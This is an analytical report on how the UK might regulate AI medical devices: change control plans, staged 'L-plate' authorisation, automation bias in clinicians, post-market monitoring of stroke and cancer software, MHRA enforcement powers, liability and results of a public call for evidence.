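The American rules could also affect British patients directly. If a device uses the planned quicker route for FDA-authorised products and comes with an American plan, British hospitals might receive updates that no British or European body has reviewed, even in outline. The guidance should say whether the MHRA would accept the plan along with the device.

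### What manufacturers found in AI Airlock

AI Airlock's evidence on change plans comes from designing and discussing them. During AI Airlock's second phase, British law did not provide for these plans, and participants said this was a significant barrier to using them.

The most detailed plan was for Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising hospital notes. It covered four kinds of change: the instructions given to the language model, the reference data, the underlying model and the settings of the monitoring system. For each, NHS England specified what would prompt the change, what evidence it would need and who had to sign it off. The scores used in daily monitoring also applied to updates, and the system would block any new version that scored below the limits for invented content, support in the source notes or completeness.

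Using the same measures for monitoring and updates is sensible because a company can then compare a new version directly with the one in use. But the safety of updates then depends on the quality of the measures. Given the scores in NHS England's tests, a limit on support in the source notes would rarely block an update, while a good version could fail the completeness limit by chance. The scores did respond to deliberate changes to the model and its instructions, which is more encouraging because the plan covers both.

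DeepX Health asked whether a change plan could allow it to retrain its skin tool if monitoring revealed poor results on darker skin. Britain has too few images of darker skin for this, so the company wanted to agree in advance on using data from abroad or artificial images. Delegates supported controlled retraining in principle but warned that artificial images could amplify bias. Retraining can also improve results for one group and worsen them for another, so the plan would need an acceptance limit for each group and enough patients to test it. If those conditions were met, this would be one of the best uses of a change plan, because patients with darker skin would otherwise wait longest for a fix.

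Eye2Gene predicts which gene is behind an inherited eye disease. Scientists keep identifying new genes, and the developer wanted to add them without a full reassessment each time. Delegates did not settle whether adding a gene changes the intended use. Octopath went further and suggested extending its slide-reading software to new types of cancer through a lighter validation process. The MHRA said such approaches were conceptually feasible within a plan but needed further exploration. That position is hard to reconcile with the delegates' request for the agency to rule out any change of intended purpose. If a plan can cover a new type of cancer, it is unclear why it could not also cover the X-ray tool's tuberculosis update.

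Delegates also asked whether a fall in measured performance could itself trigger an update under a plan. They noted that such plans are not generally meant for responding to device failures. A manufacturer can foresee that hospitals will buy new scanners and write the retraining into its plan, but it cannot do this for a disease variant that does not exist yet. Change control plans would therefore speed up the repairs that manufacturers anticipated, while fixes for the most surprising failures might still have to wait for a full assessment.

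### Products built on another company's model

A summarising tool may run on a general-purpose language model that another company owns and updates. The tool's summaries might therefore change even if the medical manufacturer changes nothing. Participants in AI Airlock said such models can alter what a product does in ways that are hard to trace to any particular change.

A plan can set when the manufacturer moves to a new version of the model and which tests that version must pass first. The manufacturer can also sign a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. To catch changes made without notice, it could run the same test notes every night, repeating each several times because a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

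A manufacturer's plan cannot bind a supplier that has not agreed to it. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the manufacturer cannot roll back to it, even if the plan describes how. Unless the manufacturer had already tested a second model, hospitals would have to write their own summaries until it found one.

NHS England's plan allowed for switching to a new model, and treated the switch as major or minor depending on whether the new model came from the same family and used the same kind of reasoning. The workshop delegates thought that even moving to another version of the same model would fall outside a plan in most cases. Their caution seems right while automatic scoring of summaries is so unreliable, though it could leave a product stuck on an old model after safer ones are available.

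Delegates also suggested that a plan should not cover changes that nobody can adequately monitor. By that standard, a product whose supplier can replace the model without notice should not qualify for a plan.

### Systems that learn continuously

Under a change plan, the manufacturer tests each new version before it is used on patients, but a system that adjusts itself after every scan leaves no point at which to do this. Baker McKenzie asked how the manufacturer of a continuously trained model could ever be certain that a change was not significant, and some delegates worried that such a system would constantly trigger significant changes.

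The manufacturer could set limits on how far the system may move from its approved settings, test it automatically every night on stored X-rays and freeze it if it fails. This would catch damage that shows up on those X-rays but not a decline in performance on the hospital's current patients. The hospital in the earlier example needed 35 weeks to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A system that learned every night would change about 245 times in that period, and nobody could tell which change caused the fall.

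The problem is worse if each hospital's copy learns separately, since results from one hospital are then weak evidence about the copy at another. A simpler solution is to let the system learn in the background and release the updated version once a quarter, after the same tests as the X-ray tool. The version used on patients would then change only at each release, but it would keep most of the benefit of new data. For most diagnostic tools, the delay seems a minor drawback.

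### Small changes that add up

Suppose the X-ray tool's plan had a looser rule that let sensitivity drop by up to one percentage point from each version to the next. Every quarterly update might pass, but after two years sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 82%. An approved body would probably have refused that drop if the company had proposed it in one step.

An easy solution to this problem is to compare each version with the one originally approved as well as with its predecessor. The 88% limit in the first version of the plan works because it is fixed. Changes in what a product does are harder to add up, since there may be no single number to track. Numan's weight-loss software was an example of this at another MHRA workshop. General diet advice seemed harmless to participants, but combined with patients' test results, a long-term memory and advice tailored to their conditions, it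 began to look like a medical device.

A plan can require the manufacturer to record all updates and review their combined effect at fixed intervals. It could also expire after a set number of updates or years, so that the approved body has to look at the whole device again. But somebody still has to decide when the device has become a different product. Delegates agreed that cumulative change needs explicit rules, but they could not say how much change should count as a different product.

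### Would manufacturers approve their own changes?

Under a change plan, the manufacturer runs the tests, reads the results and releases the update. A sceptic could reasonably say that this lets companies approve their own changes when they have a commercial reason to find each version good enough.

Manufacturers already exercise a good deal of discretion over updates. At present, a company makes the first judgement about whether its change is significant, as Panakeia did when it compared its two versions. With a plan, the company would have to meet a numerical limit that the approved body had already agreed, and keep records that an auditor could check. For devices in Class IIa and above, that could mean more control over routine updates than there is now.

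That reply depends on the test being valid. A version of the X-ray tool with a true sensitivity of 85% has about a 3% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the company trained ten such versions, tested them all on the same 500 cancers and released any that passed, the chance of at least one passing could exceed a quarter. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because training many versions and keeping the best is normal practice in machine learning.

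The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the company to report failures as well as passes. Having another organisation hold the test images and run the final test would be safer still. The MHRA accepts that data for benchmarking a device in a regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development work, but it has not decided who would own or update the data. Without an independent collection, an approved body would have to trust the company's account of how many versions it tried.

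## Early use under supervision

Change control plans are for devices that have already passed an assessment. For an entirely new model, some of the best evidence would come from hospitals using it, but hospitals cannot normally buy it until it has passed. The Commission's answer is staged authorisation, in which a few hospitals use the device on patients under supervision while the manufacturer gathers the evidence for full authorisation.

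The release *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares early use under supervision to a learner driver's L-plates. The device would work in real conditions while somebody experienced watched. But a learner must pass a test with an independent examiner before driving alone. The release does not specify who would assess the device, what standard it would have to meet or how long it could remain under supervision.

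### What the government has settled

The government has settled none of the details. In October the MHRA committed only to "exploring new staged authorisation pathways". The Commission's proposal is more specific, though HTN's summary of it leaves many questions unanswered.

| Question | The Commission's proposal | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use the device? | Healthcare providers that can show enough "AI readiness" | How much is enough, and who checks |
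| Under what limits? | Close supervision, tight guardrails and extra risk controls | Which controls, how many patients and for how long |
| What evidence? | Safety and performance in real use | Which measures, and how many cases |
| What leads to full authorisation? | Good enough evidence from the first stage | The pass mark, and who applies it |
| What leads to restriction or withdrawal? | No trigger in the release or in HTN's summary | The results, or missed deadlines, that would count |

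A complete set of rules for the cancer-detection software might allow its use for up to two years at three hospitals, each with about 100 cancers a year among its scans. Radiologists would read every scan, and the software could raise a suspicion but could not clear anyone. The manufacturer would have to collect 253 confirmed cancers, enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85%. That would take the three hospitals about ten months, plus up to a year for the last diagnoses to arrive.

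If sensitivity holds up, the software gets full authorisation. If it holds up on two makes of scanner but not on a third, the authorisation covers only those two. If it falls short everywhere, or the manufacturer has not delivered the results after two years, the permission lapses and the hospitals switch the software off. These numbers are invented, but real rules would need to cover each outcome. The deadline is probably the most important rule, because without one a manufacturer with disappointing results could keep collecting data.

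The MHRA can already authorise a device that has not passed its assessment, but only in exceptional cases, to protect health. A routine path for promising new models would presumably need new regulations.

### How it differs from research, a sandbox and full approval

Staged authorisation resembles three existing arrangements. The main differences are whether patients receive the device as part of their care and what happens if the evidence never arrives.

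| Arrangement | Do patients receive the device as care? | If the evidence never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigation | No, they take part in research | The device stays off the market |
| Sandbox trial, such as AI Airlock | Not by virtue of the trial | The device's legal status does not change |
| Staged authorisation | Yes, at selected hospitals | Undecided |
| Full approval with surveillance | Yes, wherever a hospital buys it | The device stays on sale unless somebody acts |

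In a clinical investigation, a research ethics committee reviews the study, patients normally give informed consent, and the manufacturer must usually notify the MHRA 60 days before it starts. A patient whose scan goes through a device with staged authorisation might get none of these protections, although the hospital would be collecting much the same data.

The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, told the Commission that people need greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research (HRA, 2026). The Commission recommended that patients be told when AI is part of their care. That seems too little at the first stage, since patients would probably also want to know that the device is still on trial.

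### Does the evidence have to come from use?

The argument for staged authorisation has two premises: some evidence can only come from use, and supervision keeps the risk low while the manufacturer gathers that evidence. If both are true, patients can benefit from a good device sooner without much danger from a bad one.

The first premise covers less than it seems to, because silent running can already measure a device's accuracy on a hospital's own patients without affecting their care. Silent running cannot show what staff would do with the results or whether patients would end up healthier. Staff might ignore correct warnings or trust wrong ones, and ABHI lists over-trust among the indirect ways such software causes harm.

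A sensible first stage would run the software but hide its results from staff until they had proved accurate. This would delay the benefit to patients by some months, but it would expose far fewer of them to a poor device.

Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare said in March that early access should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to show that their systems are safe, perform well and improve patient outcomes (*Summary minutes*, 2026). A manufacturer probably could not show all of this beforehand, because one that already had proof of better outcomes would have little need for early access. It would be more realistic to require evidence of accuracy before the first stage and evidence of outcomes before full authorisation.

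That division would also limit how far staged authorisation could justify the lighter pre-sale checks that Tallon favours. If nobody measured a device's accuracy until patients were relying on it, the scheme would depend entirely on supervision.

### Does supervision catch the errors?

Public support for medical AI depends heavily on human oversight. The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. According to the Commission's September release, accuracy was the participants' top priority, and human oversight was a critical condition for their support. Experiments with doctors suggest that oversight improves accuracy much less than the participants may have hoped.

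Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced group 46%.

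These radiologists were not treating real patients, and the suggestions were wrong more often than a good product's would be. But the fall was very large, and experience only partly protected against it.

A larger American experiment found a smaller effect. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. An ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model hardly helped, although such explanations are a popular remedy for over-trust.

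Doctors also overrule AI when it is right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists were no more accurate on average with an AI system's predictions than without them, although the system alone outperformed most of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. A supervised trial could therefore make a good device look useless, as well as making a bad one look safe.

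The people supervising a device may also become worse at spotting its mistakes the longer they use it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. When the doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before its introduction. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

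How much this matters depends on how good the device is. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10 of every 100 cancers. With the software, the radiologist accepts every correct flag and also catches some of the cancers the software misses.

| Software's true sensitivity | Missed by the software, per 100 cancers | Missed by both, if the radiologist catches 90% of those | Missed by both, if the radiologist catches 50% |
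|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 3 | 15 |

The 90% column is optimistic because it assumes that cancers the software misses are no harder than others for a person to see. The last column is closer to what the experiments suggest. If the software is as good as advertised, patients are better off even with weak supervision than with the radiologist alone, but if its true sensitivity is 70%, they are worse off, with 15 missed cancers instead of 10. Nobody can yet be sure which row applies to a device at the first stage, because the stage is meant to establish how sensitive the device is.

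The best safeguard is probably to have radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's result. They would then be about as likely to find a cancer as before, whatever the software did, provided they knew their reading counted. But this saves no time, and hospitals often want the tool in order to save time. It also cannot show how radiologists behave when they see the result first, as many would after full authorisation. To test that, the manufacturer would need a second step, with a second radiologist rereading a sample of cases.

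AI scribes already have a similar mix of checks. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Accurx, which sells a scribe, says that clinicians sign off every note and that it reviews a random sample each month. The monthly review is arguably more informative than the sign-off, because someone reading notes to find mistakes is less likely to overlook them.

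The Commission seems to have recognised that supervision depends on the device's design as well as the clinician's diligence. It recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The Commission also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for risks they cannot realistically manage. A first stage that relied on a tired doctor to notice every error would expose the doctor to this kind of blame.

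### What happened with medicines

Regulators have long let some medicines onto the market early, provided that the company supplies better evidence later. In the United States this is called accelerated approval. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on evidence that it shrinks tumours, for instance, but the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The agency had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10 (22%), and 7 (15%) were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life, so at least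 nine received regular approval without that proof.

The promised trials were often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since the programme began in 1992 still had unfinished trials. Thirty-five of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require a company to have its trial under way before approval.

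European rules put more pressure on companies, because they must apply every year to renew a conditional authorisation. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency reported on the scheme's first ten years. Of 30 medicines, 11 had moved to full authorisation, companies had withdrawn 2 for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The agency had not revoked any. That could mean the agency chose well, or that regulators find it hard to take away a medicine that patients already use.

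AI devices should do better than medicines in some respects. A cancer drug trial may need years to show longer survival, whereas the three hospitals in the earlier example could measure sensitivity in under two years. An accelerated approval also lets a drug company sell to every eligible patient, so the company gains little by finishing its trial quickly and could lose a lot if the results are disappointing. A manufacturer limited to three hospitals would have a strong commercial reason to finish, but that incentive would disappear if the MHRA let more hospitals use the device before the manufacturer had produced the evidence.

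Devices are harder than drugs in other respects. Unlike a drug, software may go through several versions during a trial, making it unclear which one the evidence supports. The MHRA would have to freeze the software during the first stage or count cases separately for each version.

The ethical case for early access may also be weaker. Accelerated approval is for serious conditions, often where patients have few other options. The Commission's release refers to "promising new models" in general, which could include a tool that reads scans slightly faster than a radiologist. Patients would lose little by waiting for such a tool.

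The main lesson from medicines is that conditions need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the manufacturer misses it. If staged permission expired unless the manufacturer proved its case, a manufacturer with late evidence would lose its permission. If permission instead continued until the MHRA found a reason to end it, patients could be exposed to an unproven device for longer.

### Which hospitals would be ready?

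The Commission's March minutes define AI readiness as a healthcare provider's ability to show that it has the systems, digital infrastructure, governance and skills to deploy AI safely and effectively. Members discussed a scheme that would sort providers into tiers and give the highest-rated ones earlier access to new systems. The chair stressed that the scheme was "not under active development".

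The September recommendations were gentler. HTN describes a toolbox from the Department of Health and Social Care that providers would use to assess their own readiness, and a shared collection of emerging practice. But self-assessment is a weak entry test for a scheme that depends on supervision. A hospital that wants a new tool has a reason to rate itself ready, much as a manufacturer has a reason to put its own software in Class I. Someone from outside should check each provider's readiness, at least for the first stage.

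In February the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also considered trusting the manufacturer instead of the hospital, through "earned autonomy", in which developers with a good record would face a lighter process before sale. According to the *Summary minutes* (2026) of that meeting, members thought this would depend on the quality of a company's surveillance after sale. A hospital's readiness seems the better basis for early use, because a company's record is weak evidence about a new model, whereas a hospital that records software versions and follows up its patients can do so for any product.

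One worry is that only well-equipped hospitals would qualify, so large teaching hospitals would get new tools first while patients at small hospitals with old computers would wait. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation and a member of the Commission, said that "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

The Commission's reply is that less prepared providers should get help to catch up. Members said in March that providers would need incentives to move up the tiers, and the toolbox is meant to help them do it. In their foreword to the recommendations, which the MHRA published, Denniston and Hughes asked readers to judge every proposal by whether AI narrows inequality. Another reply is that early access brings risk as well as privilege. The first patients may get a device that does not work, and a hospital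 that cannot monitor it is the least able to detect the failure.

These replies address fairness reasonably well, if funding follows the toolbox, but they don't address the effect on the evidence. A device could gain full authorisation on evidence from the three best-prepared hospitals in the country and then be sold to all the others. Well-equipped hospitals tend to have newer scanners, more complete records and more specialists to catch mistakes. The performance of Kopanitsa's systems declined as more of their inputs were late or missing, and such gaps are likely to be a bigger problem at hospitals that did not qualify.

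The MHRA could avoid this by adding a step before full authorisation, in which a few ordinary hospitals use the device with outside help to monitor it. Their patients would have access to the device sooner, and the results would come from the kind of hospital where most people will encounter it.

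## Who monitors, who reports and who can act

Monitoring a device helps patients only if someone acts on the results. The fourth claim in the case for monitoring is that measuring a decline in performance leads to a correction in time to prevent harm, and the fifth is that the benefit is worth the cost. Both claims depend on how manufacturers, hospitals and the MHRA divide the work.

Under the Commission's proposals, manufacturers and hospitals would do most of the measuring, because they hold the software, the scans and the diagnoses. The MHRA would receive the results and step in when something was wrong. According to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the Commission wanted regulators to have "the visibility they need to act quickly". It did not propose that officials watch every device, although the headline of Satija's report, which translates as "United Kingdom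 will monitor AI-based medical devices", could give that impression.

### How the Commission would share the work

The Commission called its approach a "shared-responsibility model". According to HTN, manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct responsibilities for safe use. An industry organisation that answered the call for evidence suggested dividing these responsibilities by "who controls what across the AI lifecycle". For example, a manufacturer controls the code and a hospital controls its scanners.

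For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, that principle would divide responsibilities roughly as follows. The details are an inference, since the Commission left much of this to contracts and later guidance.

| Who | What they hold | What they would analyse | Whom they would tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Code, version history, complaints from all customers | Performance across all hospitals | MHRA, approved body, hospitals |
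| Hospital | Scans, final diagnoses, records of local changes | Performance on its own patients | Manufacturer, MHRA |
| Clinician | Knowledge of the individual patient | Whether the result fits this patient | Hospital, Yellow Card scheme |
| MHRA | Reports on every manufacturer's devices | Patterns across products and hospitals | Hospitals and the public |

Device law places detailed duties on manufacturers, but it does not require British hospitals to report incidents. Whether hospitals report them currently depends on NHS policy, the hospitals' contracts and how conscientious their staff are.

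Sharing responsibility can also lead each party to wait for another to act. In March 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, held a discussion on liability with the MHRA and 18 organisations, including law firms and the bodies that defend doctors. Participants thought that accountability for monitoring performance, overseeing updates and resolving problems was already fragmented. The model would help only if it named one party for each task, rather than saying, for example, that "manufacturers and providers should monitor performance".

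The division of work also assumes that a hospital is involved. Commissioners discussed AI products sold directly to the public, according to the minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting. If someone checks a mole at home with a phone app, the company has the app's answer and a hospital may later have the biopsy result, but nobody has both. The company could ask users what happened, but many would not reply, and those who did might not be typical.

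### A hospital that suspects its stroke software

Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain and alerts a specialist when it finds one. Doctors can often remove the blockage, but the benefit shrinks with every hour of delay. The hospital scans 1,000 patients a year, and 100 of them have a blockage. The software found 90% of blockages in a study before its approval, so the hospital should expect it to miss about five every six months.

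This device is easier to monitor than the cancer software. A specialist normally reads the scan soon afterwards, so the hospital can learn the correct answer within days instead of a year. Slow corrections here are probably due to how people work together rather than how long the diagnosis takes.

Suppose a stroke consultant notices that the AI software missed two blockages in one week. This is weak evidence of a fault, because software that works normally will sometimes miss two in a week. The consultant may mention it to a colleague but not report it. Some health professionals told the Commission that they did not know the Yellow Card scheme accepted reports about devices, and others said that workload discouraged reporting.

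If the consultant does raise it, the hospital's clinical safety officer can look into it. Two NHS standards in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their products, require each side to appoint such an officer and keep a hazard log. The log for this software probably already lists missed blockages, with the specialist's own reading as the safeguard. But the standards do not set an accuracy below which a hospital must switch a tool off.

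The officer finds that the software missed 10 of the last 50 blockages. If it still found 90% of blockages, a result this bad would occur in only about one half-year in 40. But if 80 hospitals used the software, about two of them would have a half-year like this through bad luck alone. The officer therefore needs to know what other hospitals have found, and has no routine way to ask.

The officer writes to the manufacturer, which knows when it changed the software and whether other customers have complained. The manufacturer wants to see the missed scans. If the contract does not require either side to share this information, their lawyers may have to negotiate terms while the software stays in use.

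Respondents to the call for evidence worried that surveillance would give companies inappropriate access to patient data. However, the hospital can report how many blockages the software missed, on which scanner and with which version, without sending any patient's records. The manufacturer needs images only to find the cause, and might then need just the ten missed scans with the names removed. Privacy is therefore a much stronger reason to take care when repairing a device than to refuse to measure its performance.

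The manufacturer finds that the hospital recently changed its scanner settings and says this explains the misses. The hospital replies that the software should cope with ordinary settings. Both may be right, but neither has much reason to put its share of the fault in writing, since a patient might later sue.

If a patient is seriously harmed, the manufacturer must report it to the MHRA, normally within 15 days, but has no fixed deadline for finishing its investigation. The MHRA could now compare results across hospitals, which no single hospital can do.

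Suppose 20 hospitals use the software, each with 50 blockages in the half-year, and six of them have the new scanner settings.

| Hospitals | Blockages | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the new settings | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Fourteen with the old settings | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| All 20 | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The comparison shows that the problem is real and suggests where it comes from. The MHRA and the manufacturer could warn the six affected hospitals immediately and let the other 14 keep using the tool. But this works only if all 20 hospitals counted in the same way and recorded their settings. No national body seems to collect such figures routinely for AI tools.

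A national audit already gathers details of most patients admitted with a stroke in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Adding the software's result to each patient's entry would probably be cheaper than building a new system. Many other conditions have no comparable audit.

Hospitals could correct the problem within days by going back to the old settings, if the new ones had no important benefit. Retraining the software would take longer, and the new version might need an assessment unless a change control plan covered it.

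The fault causes about five extra missed blockages a month across the six affected hospitals. Specialists reading the scans would find many of these, but perhaps later than if an alert had prompted them to look. If each side takes two months to answer the other, the dispute over who is to blame could do as much harm as a slow test for drift.

### What the recommendations would change

The weakest part of this story is that it depends on one consultant noticing two misses. Regular performance reports would address this, because if the manufacturer had to publish or submit a miss rate every six months, somebody would have to count misses even when nobody suspected a problem. The manufacturer could only do this if hospitals told it the final diagnoses, so a reporting duty on companies would not work well unless hospitals also committed to sharing them.

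The Commission proposed to obtain that commitment through contracts. When a manufacturer sells to a healthcare provider, the contract would set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both. HTN quotes the Commission's hope that this would stop frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In the stroke example, a useful contract would cover at least these points:

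- The hospital sends monthly counts of blockages and misses, by scanner and software version.
- The manufacturer gives notice of updates, and the hospital gives notice of changes to its scanners.
- The manufacturer answers a reported decline within a fixed number of days and keeps old versions of the software so that it can rerun them.
- The hospital may switch the software off during an investigation without paying a penalty.

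A national template would be better than leaving each hospital to negotiate these terms. A large teaching hospital can insist on them, but a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. A template would also make the counts comparable, which is the main thing missing from the stroke case.

A process for reporting degradation would let the manufacturer tell the MHRA about a decline in performance without first establishing that it had harmed somebody. Existing law already treats such a decline as an incident, so the process would partly be a clearer way to report what companies should report anyway. A threshold for how large a decline counts would still help. If the MHRA asked for every result as unusual as ten misses in 50, it would receive many reports about software that was working normally.

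The Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports about AI devices, but one health professional asked the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare for a central system that "mirrors" it, in which staff could report errors and misdiagnoses by AI. Other respondents wanted guidance on what to report and what to leave out, which would be much cheaper than a second system.

At a discussion that the technology trade association techUK held with the MHRA in February 2026, eight organisations considered how to monitor AI after sale. Participants suggested building incident reports into electronic health records and having the software keep its own logs. A doctor could then file a report by pressing one button, and the system would attach the version number and the time of the scan. This would save effort and produce better reports, but it would not help with mistakes that nobody notices.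 Participants also said that reports from clinicians were not enough.

The Commission used the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles as its model for public safety information. These web pages list reports of suspected side effects for each medicine. AJ Bell's *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* says that healthcare providers and the public could receive early warnings of possible problems more quickly.

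A list of incidents alone would have the same weakness as the FDA's database, and companies might start to discourage reports. The page for the stroke software should also show how many patients it was used on, how many blockages it missed and when someone last checked. Hospitals choosing between two products would probably use this information more than patients would, which could put more commercial pressure on manufacturers than an occasional fine.

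### Powers the MHRA already has

The Commission asked for tougher enforcement, but the MHRA already has enforcement powers under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. It can require a company to supply information, order it to comply with the law, suspend the supply of a device during an investigation and restrict a device to protect people's safety. Ignoring such an order is a criminal offence.

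| Measure | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Obtain a manufacturer's surveillance reports | Nothing new: the MHRA can ask for them now |
| Suspend or restrict an unsafe device | Nothing new |
| Prosecute a company that breaks device law | Nothing new |
| Fine a company without prosecuting it | Ministers to bring penalties into operation, probably with further rules |
| Require accuracy measurements at set intervals | New regulations, to be certain of the duty |
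| Require hospitals to supply performance data | New regulations or NHS contracts |
| Publish more safety information | Mostly money and staff, with limits on confidential data |

The entry on fines is less straightforward than the recommendation suggests, because the 2021 Act already contains a civil penalty scheme under which the regulator could fine a company for an offence without taking it to court. The scheme does not appear to be in routine use. If it is not, the government may need to activate and adapt this power, which should be quicker than passing a new Act.

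The same Act lets ministers make regulations for national information systems on the safety and performance of devices. Ministers could use these systems to collect counts from hospitals, as in the stroke example. They have had this possible legal route to national comparisons for several years, but deciding what hospitals should send and paying them to do it is harder.

At present, a manufacturer that never measures its software's miss rate may not clearly be breaking any rule, so a larger fine would not change its behaviour. The government should settle manufacturers' duty to measure this rate before it spends much effort on the size of fines.

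What the MHRA would punish also matters. If a company risked a fine whenever its results got worse, it would have a reason to measure as little as possible. Fining companies that fail to measure, hide a decline or ignore one would give them the opposite incentive. The Commission's wording concerns manufacturers that fail to comply with legal requirements, so it allows that approach but does not guarantee it.

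### Compensation for patients

The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers under one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. For now, a patient therefore has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation rather than the software. The firm was expecting a fuller statement from the taskforce on liability for harm caused by AI.

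Suppose the stroke software misses a blockage, the specialist also overlooks it, and the patient is left disabled. The patient could claim that the hospital was negligent, but the hospital might reply that its staff reasonably relied on an approved product. The patient could instead claim that the product was defective, but it is not settled how far Britain's 1987 product liability law applies to software supplied on its own. The manufacturer would also point out that it never promised the software would find more than 90% of blockages.

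Monitoring data would help the patient here, though perhaps not enough. If the records show that the software was missing 20% of blockages at the time instead of 10%, half of those misses would have happened anyway. A civil court normally asks whether the fault more likely than not caused the harm, and a 50% probability just fails that test. If the miss rate had risen to 25%, the probability would be 60%, which would pass.

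There may be better evidence about an individual patient's case if an update caused the decline. An expert could run the old version on the patient's scan and see whether it would have found the blockage, which is another reason for manufacturers to keep old versions. This test would not help if a new scanner setting caused the decline, because nobody has a scan of that patient taken with the old setting.

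Most respondents to the call for evidence thought liability law had gaps or was unfit for AI, but they disagreed about how serious the problem was. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public called the law insufficient, as did about half of health professionals and healthcare providers. In industry, 62% thought existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty.

Participants in techUK's discussion preferred clearer guidance on where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins, a reasonable view for a company that wants to avoid waiting years for new legislation. The case for going further came from the Ada Lovelace Institute's discussion, where participants thought that clinicians, and by extension the NHS, could bear most of the financial risk while companies further up the supply chain were protected. Calling a product "decision support" can add to clinicians'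 risk because the label implies that the doctor made the decision.

The risk to NHS hospital doctors is usually more professional than financial. A patient normally claims against the hospital, which pays through a state-run scheme. But a doctor may still face a complaint to the professional regulator over a mistake that began with the software.

According to HTN, the Commission asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring healthcare organisations together so that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". That test resembles the one for negligence. A patient whose hospital, doctor and software supplier all acted reasonably might get nothing, even if the software caused the injury. A no-fault scheme would cover this patient, but the government would have to fund it.

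According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026), commissioners also discussed faster ways to settle disputes because long court cases could disrupt early access to new products. Faster decisions would also benefit injured patients, provided they are not offered less as a result.

Uncertainty over liability could also weaken monitoring. A hospital that discovers its software is missing 20% of blockages and keeps using it is in a worse legal position than one that never checked. A duty to measure would largely remove this advantage, because failing to check would itself be a fault.

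### What the call for evidence found

HTN reports totals of 73% dissatisfied on safety and performance and 65% on surveillance. The text of the official summary instead gives ranges across groups, 58% to 81% for safety and performance and 61% to 68% for surveillance, which are consistent with those totals.

HTN reported that 34% of respondents wanted "significant reform" and 35% a "complete overhaul", but the official summary gives those figures for patients and the public only. In most other groups, between 54% and 59% chose significant reform, so patients and the public were unusual in being almost evenly split between the two options.

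The largest disagreement was over whether the rules are too strict.

| Group | Too loose or somewhat loose | Too restrictive or somewhat restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 77% | At most 23% |
| Health professionals | 52% | 37% |
| Healthcare providers | 38% | 48% |
| Industry | At most 35% | 65% |

People seem to have answered partly according to which mistakes would harm them. A patient can be harmed by a bad product and may never hear of a good one that arrived late, whereas every month of delay hurts a company. Healthcare providers leaned towards industry's side, which is more interesting because they see both the harm from bad products and the harm from waiting for good ones.

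At least 61% of every group, including industry, said the current framework for surveillance was insufficient. One industry organisation told the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that regulation should move "from reactive incident reporting to a proactive, lifecycle model". Companies may hope for easier market entry in return. The industry group also included approved bodies, which earn fees from assessing devices, and some respondents sell monitoring. Even so, the agreement across groups makes stronger monitoring one of the less controversial parts of the reform.

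These percentages do not measure public opinion, because the 761 respondents chose to take part. Every question was also optional, and 68% of those who stated their capacity responded as individuals.

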